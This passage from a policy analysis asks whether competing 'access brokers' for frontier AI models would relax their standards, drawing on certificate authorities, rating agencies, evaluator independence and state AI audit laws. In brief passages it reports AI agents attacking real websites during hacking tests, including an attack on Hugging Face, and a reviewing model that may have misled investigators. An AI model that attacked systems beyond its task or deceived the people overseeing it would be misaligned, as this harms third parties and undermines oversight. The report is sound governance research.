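The maximum life of a certificate is also falling, from 398 days to 47 by March 15, 2029, according to Rivera, Nelson and Smith in *Upcoming PKI and Browser Root Store Changes*. This limits how long an undetected false certificate remains useful, but it would not have prevented the attack in Iran. A 47-day certificate issued on July 10, 2011, would have worked until August 26, only two days before the Gmail user posted his warning.

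Most websites no longer have anyone check who runs them. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* estimates that free, automated authorities issue about 77% of certificates, with Let's Encrypt alone issuing 54.5%. Their software tests only whether the applicant controls the domain name. Extended validation was never common. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2013 survey that found it on 8% of sites. When Google proposed in 2017 that Chrome stop displaying Symantec's extended-validation status, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, expected most users to ignore the change or not notice it.

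The lighter check is enough to stop someone from intercepting traffic to a bank's real website, and free certificates have helped many more sites encrypt their traffic. But the check does not stop a fraudster from registering a name that looks like the bank's and getting a valid certificate for it. Because the check is automated, an authority also has little room to favour a customer, and a free authority has no fee to lose by refusing one. Access brokers could not adopt a similarly light check without giving up vetting.

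### Why browser makers could be strict

A few browser makers act on behalf of billions of users. If one large browser rejects an authority's certificates, the websites that use them lose many of their visitors and have to switch to another authority. Bond investors are too scattered to drive issuers away from a rating agency in this way.

Browser makers also do not depend on certificate authorities' fees, so they lose little income by removing an authority. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers have a strong interest in public confidence in the web, since people who feel safe online use it more. Buying power alone would not be enough to keep standards high, since large life insurers could press for stricter ratings but often prefer generous ones. Browser makers were able to discipline certificate authorities because they were concentrated, did not depend on the authorities' fees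 and wanted accurate certification.

The same concentration gives a few companies a great deal of power. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, calls this kind of system a "collective authority structure". But Salz (2025), in *New SSL/TLS certs to each live no longer than 47 days*, argues that the browser makers hold the real power in the CA/Browser Forum. He says there are between one and four of them, depending on how one counts, and that they can put a certificate authority out of business.

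Browser makers can also use their power over root lists for purposes that have less to do with careless authorities. The rule behind the removal of DigiCert's three roots forbids authorities to use a root on Chrome's list for anything except websites. According to Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, this rules out uses such as signing software and securing e-mail. Separate roots may well be safer, but organisations that relied on the old ones had to change their systems because of one browser maker's decision.

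Google has a further conflict of interest because it runs its own certificate authority, which issues 13.5% of web certificates by TechnologyChecker's estimate. When Google removes a competitor, some of that competitor's customers may move to Google. Google probably did not remove Symantec and Entrust just to win business, because the evidence against them was public and other browser makers also acted. A smaller authority that only Google wanted to remove would have less protection against a self-interested decision.

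## Who grants access to frontier AI models, 2025 to 2026

In most cases, AI developers both set the conditions for outside access to their models and decide on each applicant themselves. A browser maker, by contrast, decides which certificate authorities to trust and leaves those authorities to check each website.

### Who decides on applications

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten publicly documented routes by which academic or non-profit researchers could get frontier models or AI computing, as they stood on September 19, 2026. Two model developers run six of these routes, with two at OpenAI and four at Anthropic. Most of the six give away credits, which pay for queries to a model, or seats, which are user accounts on a subscription.

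Two developer schemes vet applicants for more sensitive work. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for cybersecurity researchers, in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, one of Lavinda's ten, offers specialised access to eligible life-science organisations. The biologist in the opening example would probably need a scheme like this, and the developer itself would decide on her application.

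Organizations other than developers run the other four routes in Lavinda's sample. An American public agency allocates computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, while the University of Toronto, Stanford University and a Connecticut consortium award credits.

Governments also get access to test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers, so even a government may need a developer's consent.

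### What the programmes leave unstated

Lavinda coded each programme's public terms in two separate AI-assisted passes. In both, nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Fewer programmes specified what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access would last, and five or seven, depending on the pass, did not state who was liable or accountable for how people used it.

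The two passes agreed on liability for only six programmes, mainly because they differed on whether someone who must administer an account is also liable for its users. Private agreements may fill some of these gaps, as Lavinda acknowledges. But if nobody has set an end date, a researcher's credentials can easily stay active after her project ends, and nobody has a strong financial reason to check when liability is unclear.

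Anthropic's life-science scheme was more specific than most. Access lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. Both passes classified liability under the scheme as shared.

Seven of the ten programmes reported no measure of how recipients used their access or what they achieved with it. Some seemed to count only awards. An access broker that measured its success by the number of approvals would look better with each one, even when it should have refused the application.

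A university's own rules may keep a researcher from starting work even after she receives an award. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could proceed without further action by her institution. Lavinda also followed one case in which she was the lead researcher. Her team had a 25-seat workspace from a developer, but her university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked for approval and received an automatic ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive answer.

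This case shows that a broker's approval might not be enough, though one case cannot establish how common such delays are. Universities could avoid these delays by accepting the broker's approval in place of their own review. Fewer people would then examine each application, so a lenient broker could do more harm.

### Whether anyone already acts as an access broker

The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute does part of a broker's work by awarding credits for Claude, Anthropic's model. But ordinary customers can buy the service these credits pay for. If the institute chooses a weak project, it wastes some credits, whereas a lenient access broker could give a dangerous applicant a model with reduced safeguards.

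Anthropic also gives credits directly to outside researchers. A researcher eligible for both programmes could therefore apply to one after being refused by the other, as in rating shopping. But the programmes have little reason to compete for researchers, because they charge no fee and each extra researcher costs them money.

The schemes for cybersecurity and life-science work involve the kind of vetting an access broker would do, but each developer vets people for its own models. Neither Lavinda nor Hurel and colleagues describe an independent body that vets researchers for several developers.

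Developers may still compete with each other for researchers. A scientist whom OpenAI refuses can ask Anthropic for a different model, and a developer that wants well-known scientists to use its models may feel some pressure to accommodate them. But a developer risks having its own model stolen, so it has more reason to be cautious than a broker would.

### Security risks and who controls them

Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven types of access in their security framework, which draws on the views of 39 experts. These are querying a model, reading its internals, altering them, seeing its configuration (such as the standing instructions that shape its answers), seeing its training and evaluation data, using the tools connected to it, and reaching the computers that run it.

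They then rate how much each type of access contributes to particular risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access makes an attack easier but is not the main way to carry it out. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts approval |
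|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Altering its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reaching its computers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A seventh risk is that an outsider learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. Training data contributes most to this risk. The framework treats real-world harm, such as a cyberattack carried out using the model, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

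Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, Hurel and colleagues give no rating for access that continues after its approval ends when the outsider can read a model's internals, but a forgotten login that still gives access to the model's weights seems at least as dangerous as one that only allows queries.

An access broker that held credentials for several developers' models would be an attractive target for attackers, who could use those credentials to reach the models. Google reported a similar attack in August 2025. Thieves had stolen login tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their accounts with the software firm Salesforce, and used the tokens to copy large amounts of those companies' data.

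In Hurel and colleagues' framework, developers alone handle the technical controls, such as secure environments for model weights and multi-factor authentication. Developers and evaluators share the contractual controls, such as promises to destroy data and report breaches, and nearly all the procedural ones, including vetting, security training and closing old accounts. The only procedural controls left entirely to the developer are approving access on a need-to-know basis and reviewing queries for suspicious patterns.

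A lenient broker could do less damage if developers kept the technical controls, because it might neglect vetting or training but could not switch off a control on the developer's own systems. Careful vetting would still matter, since technical controls cannot reveal a researcher's motives.

The list of controls has no separate entry for tampering, even though Hurel and colleagues consider the power to alter a model the most dangerous type of access. The nearest measure, requiring researchers to fine-tune the model in an isolated environment, appears in the entry for bypassing safeguards.

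### When the model itself reaches real systems

This framework mostly concerns people who misuse a model or leak it by accident. Hurel and colleagues recognise that a model can also misbehave by itself, but they mostly leave that possibility aside. Such misbehaviour became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* recounts.

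Some tests were misconfigured in a way that let models reach real systems. An outside testing partner can make this mistake without bad intent, and checking its employees' identities would not reveal it. An access broker would therefore need to check what a model could reach during a project, such as whether the test computers had an open internet connection.

### Who pays outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test developers' models or review their safety practices, and they already compete for work in a small market. They include METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue unintended goals; and SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities. Unlike access brokers, which would judge researchers, evaluators judge developers. But they also need access from those developers, so they are applicants as well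 as certifiers.

Developers currently choose and pay for their own evaluations (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). METR is a partial exception. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*), but it works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

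The free computing can be worth a lot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the attack, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It examined the activity of about 1,200 agents and relied on an OpenAI model to read their messages. The investigators could not rule out that this model, a version of which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

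A provider's credits give an evaluator less security than a grant does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, because the provider cannot simply withdraw them during the funded period, and treats credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among the cases studied, including twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators that designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval.

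Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four, and it reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that insisted on 20 days might get no access.

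Evaluators could also be influenced in what they write by worry about future access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand evidence from a supporter of regulation, but it describes the same pressure that rating analysts faced from banks. An evaluator can lose access as well as income, so even one that refuses developers' money may feel the pressure.

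### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the year's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would be able to watch a model develop during training and question staff directly, whereas earlier evaluators often had a few days with a nearly finished model.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

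On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. An evaluator should not belong to or be governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Nothing in the public terms suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings. But NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools. If that work is significant, the arrangement fails the letter's second condition. The work could also give Accenture more to lose from a critical report than the evaluation fee.

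The agreement is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would work for other developers. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them. But Anthropic could more easily replace a strict evaluator if it already had others, although a problem that another evaluator had found would also be harder to hide.

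Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would use its own funding rather than take direct payment. AFP reports that some critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, consider METR too close to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a broader version of this problem. There are few qualified evaluators, and many share professional and social networks with developers' employees. They may therefore overlook the same risks as those employees, even if nobody pays them to do so.

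### Who controls what evaluators publish

Even a strict evaluator can fail to warn anyone if the developer controls its report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence".

Negotiations over the details were more difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

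Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could control their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. A new evaluator would therefore have to satisfy Anthropic while trying to build a reputation for independence. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports, but that it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

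Developers have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, especially if an evaluator's staff could take them to a competitor. But others may need the same information to judge a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a training method makes a model more deceptive. If the developer treats the method as a trade secret, the evaluator might publicly report only that the model was sometimes deceptive. Other developers would not learn which method to avoid, and readers could not judge how well the evidence supported the finding.

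Edits can also change how serious a finding appears without removing it. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, but that researchers said the main conclusions had not changed.

The companies and evaluators were also discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule only to individual employees would protect secrets with little loss of independence, but applying it to whole evaluation firms would make each firm depend much more on a single client.

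### What the laws say about choosing an assessor

Several American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Some of these laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of four state laws and a federal bill.

| Measure | What it requires | Who approves assessors |
|---|---|---|
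| California SB 813, enacted in September | Developers need not obtain an assessment | A state agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405, enacted in September | AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | The law names no approving authority |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted in May | Companies may volunteer for assessment in a pilot | A state department approves up to five IVOs |
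| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July | Large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | The Department of Commerce would license IVOs |

These measures generally regulate who may act as an assessor and let developers choose among those who qualify. None of them, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, has a public body assign an assessor to a particular developer. The SEC similarly recognised certain rating agencies and let issuers hire the one they wanted.

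California's SB 813 requires the state to certify its first independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 1, 2028. IVOs must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, so a developer that dislikes a strict assessor can go without an assessment, unless customers or regulators come to expect one.

Illinois requires the audit. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers, but the law does not name an authority to decide in advance who meets that standard. If an ordinary audit fee counts as a financial tie, someone other than the developer will have to pay it. Otherwise, an auditor could qualify while depending on a developer for repeat business.

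Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This benefit resembles the regulatory value of an investment-grade rating. The state sets the risk standards, so an IVO could not openly adopt weaker ones to attract clients, but it could apply the state's standards less carefully.

The federal bill would combine compulsory assessment with licensing. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have licensed IVOs assess frontier models twice a year, but would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A careless IVO would face little risk from lawsuits, so licensing would have to provide most of the discipline.

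On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. The promise is voluntary. California's governor has asked an expert group whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. The group's recommendations are due in November.

The European Union has given some oversight to experts whose positions do not depend on a developer. In June 2026 it established a 60-member scientific panel. The panel can alert the European Commission to a specific risk from a general-purpose model, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. But TNW notes that these rules do not settle who pays for the computing that a large investigation needs.

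The American measures cover people who assess AI systems. An organisation that only vets researchers for access would probably fall outside them, so developers could set its standards by contract and decide whether to use one broker or several.

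## Whether competing access brokers would relax their standards

Competition would probably make access brokers laxer about some standards and stricter about others. Researchers want quick admission and few duties, while developers want to protect their models and secrets, so brokers competing for both would face opposing pressures. There seems to be no direct evidence, so predictions must rely on comparisons with other certifiers.

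### How access brokers compare with other certifiers

| What the certifier judges | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who bears the harm | When errors show | What happened to standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, as Fitch grew | Issuer | Issuer | Investors | After years | Probably loosened, though researchers disagree |
| Corporate bonds, when Egan-Jones entered | Investors | Investors | Investors | After years | S&P's ratings improved |
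| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Bank | Bank | Investors, then the wider economy | After years, then nearly all at once | Loosened |
| Commercial mortgage bonds after 2008 | Bank | Bank | Investors | After years | Loosened where new agencies gained ground |
| Insurers' financial strength | Insurer | Insurer | Policyholders | When an insurer fails | The new agency was stricter than the old one |
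| Life insurers' privately rated bonds | Insurer or issuer | Insurer or issuer | Policyholders | Often within a few years | Too generous on average |
| Vehicles | Motorist | Motorist | People who breathe the exhaust | Rarely, without a roadside test | Loosened, mostly with the first competitor |
| Factories in Gujarat | Factory | Factory | People living nearby | Rarely, without a repeat measurement | Very low until the trial changed the system |
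| Websites | Website owner | Website owner, if anyone | Visitors to any website | Within weeks, or sooner through public logs | Common rules tightened, but identity checks became lighter |
| Researchers seeking model access | Researcher, from the brokers a developer accepts | Undecided | The public, and the developer if someone steals its model | Perhaps never | No evidence yet |

Standards fell, or were already low, in most cases where the party being judged chose the certifier. Insurer ratings and website certificates turned out better because someone who wanted an accurate judgement could reject the insurer or website. A company buying a large insurance policy could avoid a weakly rated insurer, and browser makers could block a website's certificate. These cases may exaggerate how often competition does harm, since researchers probably study certifiers that failed more often than ones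 that worked well.

A broker's errors would be especially hard to see. Suppose a strict broker has a 1% chance each year of admitting someone who causes a serious incident that investigators trace back to it, and a lax broker has a 5% chance. After five years, 95% of strict brokers and 77% of lax ones would still have clean records, so a developer choosing between them would learn little from their records.

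### Standards that would hold and standards that would slip

Developers would probably keep brokers strict about anything that protects the model itself. They have the most to lose from theft and can check many of the controls on their own systems. For instance, login records show whether a researcher used a hardware security key. Researchers may prefer a simple password, but a broker that allowed one could lose a developer's business.

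Brokers are more likely to relax the rules on storing dangerous answers. If the biologist keeps instructions for making a pathogen on her laboratory's shared drive, the developer can't see how well she protects them. A leak might embarrass the developer or lead to a lawsuit, but strangers would bear most of the harm.

Competition would probably also weaken some parts of vetting more than others. Developers want reliable identity checks because an impostor may be a thief or work for a competitor. Competition seems most likely to lower the standard for judging whether a biologist's project justifies access to a model with reduced safeguards. A broker that asks hard questions about this will lose applicants to one that doesn't, and the developer gains little from those questions unless it expects to suffer from the misuse.

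The two kinds of client disagree about how deep access should go. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), researchers tend to ask for more, while developers have strong incentives to limit what outside auditors can see unless the law requires otherwise. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading models had involved little more than queries. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some evaluators much deeper access. A broker that wanted to please developers could still offer only queries to researchers whose projects needed more.

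Security is sometimes a good reason to refuse deeper access, but developers have alternatives to refusing. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms at a developer's offices and an interface that would let outsiders run tests on a model's internals without copying its weights. They argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to common existing practices. They also point out that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

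### Pressure to turn away critical researchers

A broker could also become too strict with researchers in order to protect developers. Deep testing can reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation and expose it to legal liability. Casper and colleagues warn that powerful companies can shape oversight by selecting which auditors get privileged access to information. A developer could do this through a broker without openly refusing anyone. If it left a broker whose researchers kept publishing embarrassing findings, other brokers would have a reason to turn such researchers away.

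Refusals of a developer's qualified critics would be hard to tell from careful vetting. Suppose two brokers each receive 100 applications, of which 30 have weak plans and another 20 come from well-qualified critics of the developer. One broker refuses the 30 weak applications. The other refuses 10 of them and all 20 critics. Both report a refusal rate of 30%, but the second broker has wrongly admitted 20 applicants with weak plans and wrongly refused the 20 critics.

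Developers have reasons to want critical research, since they would rather hear about a flaw from a scientist than from a victim, but they may want to hear about it privately. Brokers that cater to developers may therefore be more likely to restrict what researchers publish than to refuse critics outright. A contract that requires the developer's approval before publication would give critics access while letting the developer control what the public learned. If every broker on the developer's list imposed that condition, researchers could not avoid it by switching brokers.

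### One applicant and three brokers

Suppose the biologist can choose among three brokers that offer the same model. Ash requires a detailed project plan, secure storage for the model's answers and a hardware key for logging in. Birch requires only the key, and Cedar requires none of these. The biologist has a vague plan, a shared drive and no key, so she meets only Cedar's requirements.

She would go to Cedar first. But the developer would soon see from its login records that the key was missing, and could drop Cedar or make it change its rules. With new rules, Cedar would be much like Birch. Ash would still lose applicants to both, because the developer's records don't show the shared drive or the vague plan.

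A broker might be strict about the key and lax about the plan because the developer is more likely to notice a missing key than a poorly reviewed plan. In an invented example, the broker earns $2,000 for admitting her and would lose $200,000 in future profit if the developer caught it breaking a rule. Breaking a rule is then profitable if the chance of getting caught is below 1%. If the developer would notice a missing key half of the time, the expected loss is $100,000. If the developer would discover a poorly reviewed plan only once in a thousand cases, the expected loss is $200, well below the $2,000 fee.

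The way a broker earns its money would change these incentives:

| Payment | Financial reason to admit her despite a weak plan | Financial reason to refuse a critic of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher pays if admitted | Strong | Only to stay on the developer's list |
| The researcher pays to apply | Weaker, but leniency attracts later applicants | Only to stay on the developer's list |
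| The developer pays for each admission | Strong | Strong, to keep the developer's business |
| The developer pays a fixed yearly fee | Weak, though careful review still costs money | Strong, to keep the developer's business |
| An outside fund pays for each application | Weaker, but leniency attracts later applicants | Only to stay on the developer's list |

If Ash charged the biologist before deciding, it could keep the fee even if it refused her. But other biologists would hear about the refusal and apply to Birch instead, much as motorists in California found lenient inspection stations. The problem would remain if an outside fund paid for each application, because the biologist would still choose the broker.

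If the developer paid each broker a fixed yearly fee, no broker would earn more by admitting her. A broker could still save money by skimming her plan, and it would have to satisfy the developer to keep its contract. Suppose she returned with a good plan, secure storage and a hardware key, but had recently published a paper about flaws in the developer's safeguards. Ash, Birch and Cedar would all have a financial reason to find something wrong with her application.

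### The debate over competing AI assessors

The closest existing debate concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would assess developers rather than researchers. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the fullest case for letting such bodies compete. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which might have to hire one of them. They propose that governments decide what results they want, license several private regulators and require each developer to hire one. Developers could switch regulators at any time.

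Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would appoint experts to license testing firms, and a firm would qualify only if its work gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, even under the best available attacks on the model. Firms would then compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any firm that fell short would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark also expect the market to draw money and engineers into inventing better tests, which they doubt governments can produce themselves.

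Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, likewise wants a competitive market of licensed assessors. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version in which developers gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom has welcomed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill introduced in July. The bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give assessors a reason to report problems.

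The bill treats a separate yearly audit differently. Large developers would hire, and could pay, their own auditors to check whether they followed their published safety frameworks. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but an auditor might still hope to be rehired.

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a market of IVOs would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. Developers want as little oversight as possible, he says, so IVOs would enforce only the government's minimum and compete on speed and price. He expects penalties to come too late and be too small to change this, and cites the $745,000 fine faced by the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would prevent shopping, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce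 better tests.

Casper and colleagues had already warned that companies might "opinion-shop" for lax AI audits and set off a race to the bottom. They based this partly on research about rating agencies, including the model by Bolton and colleagues and Baghai and Becker's study of S&P. It is therefore reasonable to apply the rating agencies' record to AI as they did, but their warning is not separate evidence that the same thing has happened in AI.

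Evidence from vehicle inspections and factory audits supports Scholl's view that licensing may not be enough. New York's inspection stations could lose their licences and Gujarat's auditors their certification, yet neither threat prevented false results. Such threats are weak when officials rarely discover false results. Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk and say that governments would need the expertise to measure results and a realistic threat of revocation.

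The market for website certificates is the best evidence for Hadfield and Clark's approach. Browser makers, which did not depend on the certificate authorities' fees, enforced common rules against even the largest commercial authority. A government licensing office could be just as independent, but it would still need something like the public logs that record issued certificates.

A market of auditors can reward strictness, contrary to Scholl's suggestion that it will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. S&P attracted insurers with a stricter standard than A.M. Best's because the insurers' customers valued it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, hope that insurers will eventually use IVOs' findings to judge AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for a disaster would want those findings to be accurate, which could reward strict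 IVOs, but only if developers needed the insurance. Freedman and Hadfield do not discuss what would happen if developers looked for the most lenient IVO.

Scholl's objection to random assignment is also only partly right. The assigned auditors in Gujarat could earn more by being accurate, so they still had a reason to improve their work. But they used established methods of measuring pollution, so the trial can't show whether assigned assessors would invent new tests for AI.

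Hadfield and Clark themselves called the rating agencies a cautionary tale in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They blamed weak government oversight and warned that, without effective oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They also noted that the market for approved rating agencies was not competitive. But more competition alone would probably not have helped, since standards for commercial mortgage bonds later loosened where new agencies gained market share.

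The proposal depends on developers being able to switch assessors easily, because a government can't credibly threaten to close an assessor that nobody can replace. But easy switching also lets a developer leave an assessor because it is strict, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Outcome-based licensing would have to be very good at detecting leniency to outweigh this incentive.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the work where the potential harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was costly. In aviation, public bodies helped design audits, gather evidence and judge it, while private auditors did much more of the work on radio devices. Access to frontier models has most of the features associated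 with public involvement, but the study did not measure which arrangements are most effective.

If a government licensed access brokers based on their results, it would have the most trouble judging their decisions about a project's purpose. Officials would rarely know whether a refused applicant would have caused harm, and an approved applicant might not misuse what she learned until years later.

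### Where the rating agency analogy is weakest

Developers can veto a broker, which is the best reason to doubt that access brokers would behave like rating agencies. Unlike scattered bond investors, a single developer could drop a broker or refuse an applicant the broker had approved. It could also monitor what researchers asked the model and learn of some bad approvals within days. A broker would have to take the threat of a veto seriously even if researchers paid its fees.

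The veto would work best against the risks that developers care about most. A developer would have a strong reason to drop a broker that admitted a thief, but less reason to drop one that approved vague projects and caused no visible trouble. It could also veto a broker that admitted too many critics.

Frontier developers are also few and would deal with the same brokers repeatedly. If five developers each supplied a fifth of a broker's income, the theft of one developer's model could cost the broker 20% of its income immediately, and more once the others heard about it. This should make brokers careful with models. But the few large banks that dominated mortgage securities seem to have made rating agencies less careful, so a few powerful clients help only when they want strict judgements.

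The market might be too small for brokers to compete for long. Hadfield and Clark doubt that two or three developers could sustain a competitive market of private regulators, since each regulator must have several clients and face some risk of losing them. The same could be true of access brokers that depended on developers' fees, although brokers paid by thousands of researchers would have a larger market.

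A developer can also cancel a researcher's credentials as soon as it becomes suspicious, whereas an investor who has bought an overrated bond may be unable to sell it without a loss. If the researcher needs hundreds of queries to do any damage, cancellation could prevent most of it, but it won't help if she already has the dangerous answer or a copy of the weights. These differences from bond ratings therefore protect developers better than they protect the public, and they offer the least protection for the judgement that competition is most likely to relax.

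### The risks of a single broker

A single broker would prevent applicants from shopping around, but a fee for each admission could still make it lenient. It might also become careless, since neither developers nor researchers could easily switch to another.

A sole broker could also become too close to developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects that private AI regulators would recruit some of their experts from frontier companies, and that these experts might still have a financial stake in their former employers. He suggests safeguards such as requiring them to sell those holdings. An access broker would probably need some of the same experts, and they might share developers' views about which research is worthwhile even after selling their shares.

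If the only broker wrongly refused a researcher, she would have nowhere else to apply. Competition could help her if another broker depended less on the developer she had criticised. It could not guarantee her access, however, because the developer would still control the model and could reject her itself.

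## Designs that keep access brokers strict

No single remedy is likely to stop both shopping and catering. The Gujarat trial succeeded with several reforms at once, and access brokers would probably need several too.

### A common minimum standard

The simplest way to stop brokers from competing to drop a requirement is to impose it on all of them. An oversight body would list the checks required for each level of access. A researcher might only have to prove her identity to query an ordinary model. For a version with reduced safeguards, she would also need a written plan, secure storage for the answers and an end date.

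Access brokers could borrow a test from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms. Kalkar and colleagues note that researchers must show that the access and the period they ask for are "necessary for, and proportionate to" their research. Under such a test, the biologist could not get a year's access to a model with reduced safeguards for a two-month experiment.

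Someone other than the brokers has to enforce the standard, as browser makers do for website certificates. Developers could do it, but they would have little reason to enforce rules that protect only the public. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, recommend an oversight board for AI auditors, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set standards, discipline auditors who broke them and decide whether auditors may sell other services to the companies they audit.

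Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. They cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it could not inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. Differences between countries may explain part of that gap.

The overseer doesn't have to be a government body. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and an appeals procedure. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in the most sensitive AI evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals. They think private firms under public oversight could handle tests that only involve querying the model. By the same reasoning, a public body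 could decide applications to view or alter a model's internals, while brokers decide applications to query it.

The standard would also need to limit how strict brokers can be, because a broker can please developers by being too strict with their critics. The rules could list the permitted grounds for refusing access. They could also bar brokers from giving a developer any control over a researcher's findings, except to remove genuine secrets.

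A written standard stops a broker from openly dropping a requirement, but the broker can still apply that requirement loosely. If the rules demand a "detailed" plan, one broker may accept two vague pages. The rules would also become outdated quickly, so the overseer would have to keep revising them to cover new risks.

### A shared register of refusals

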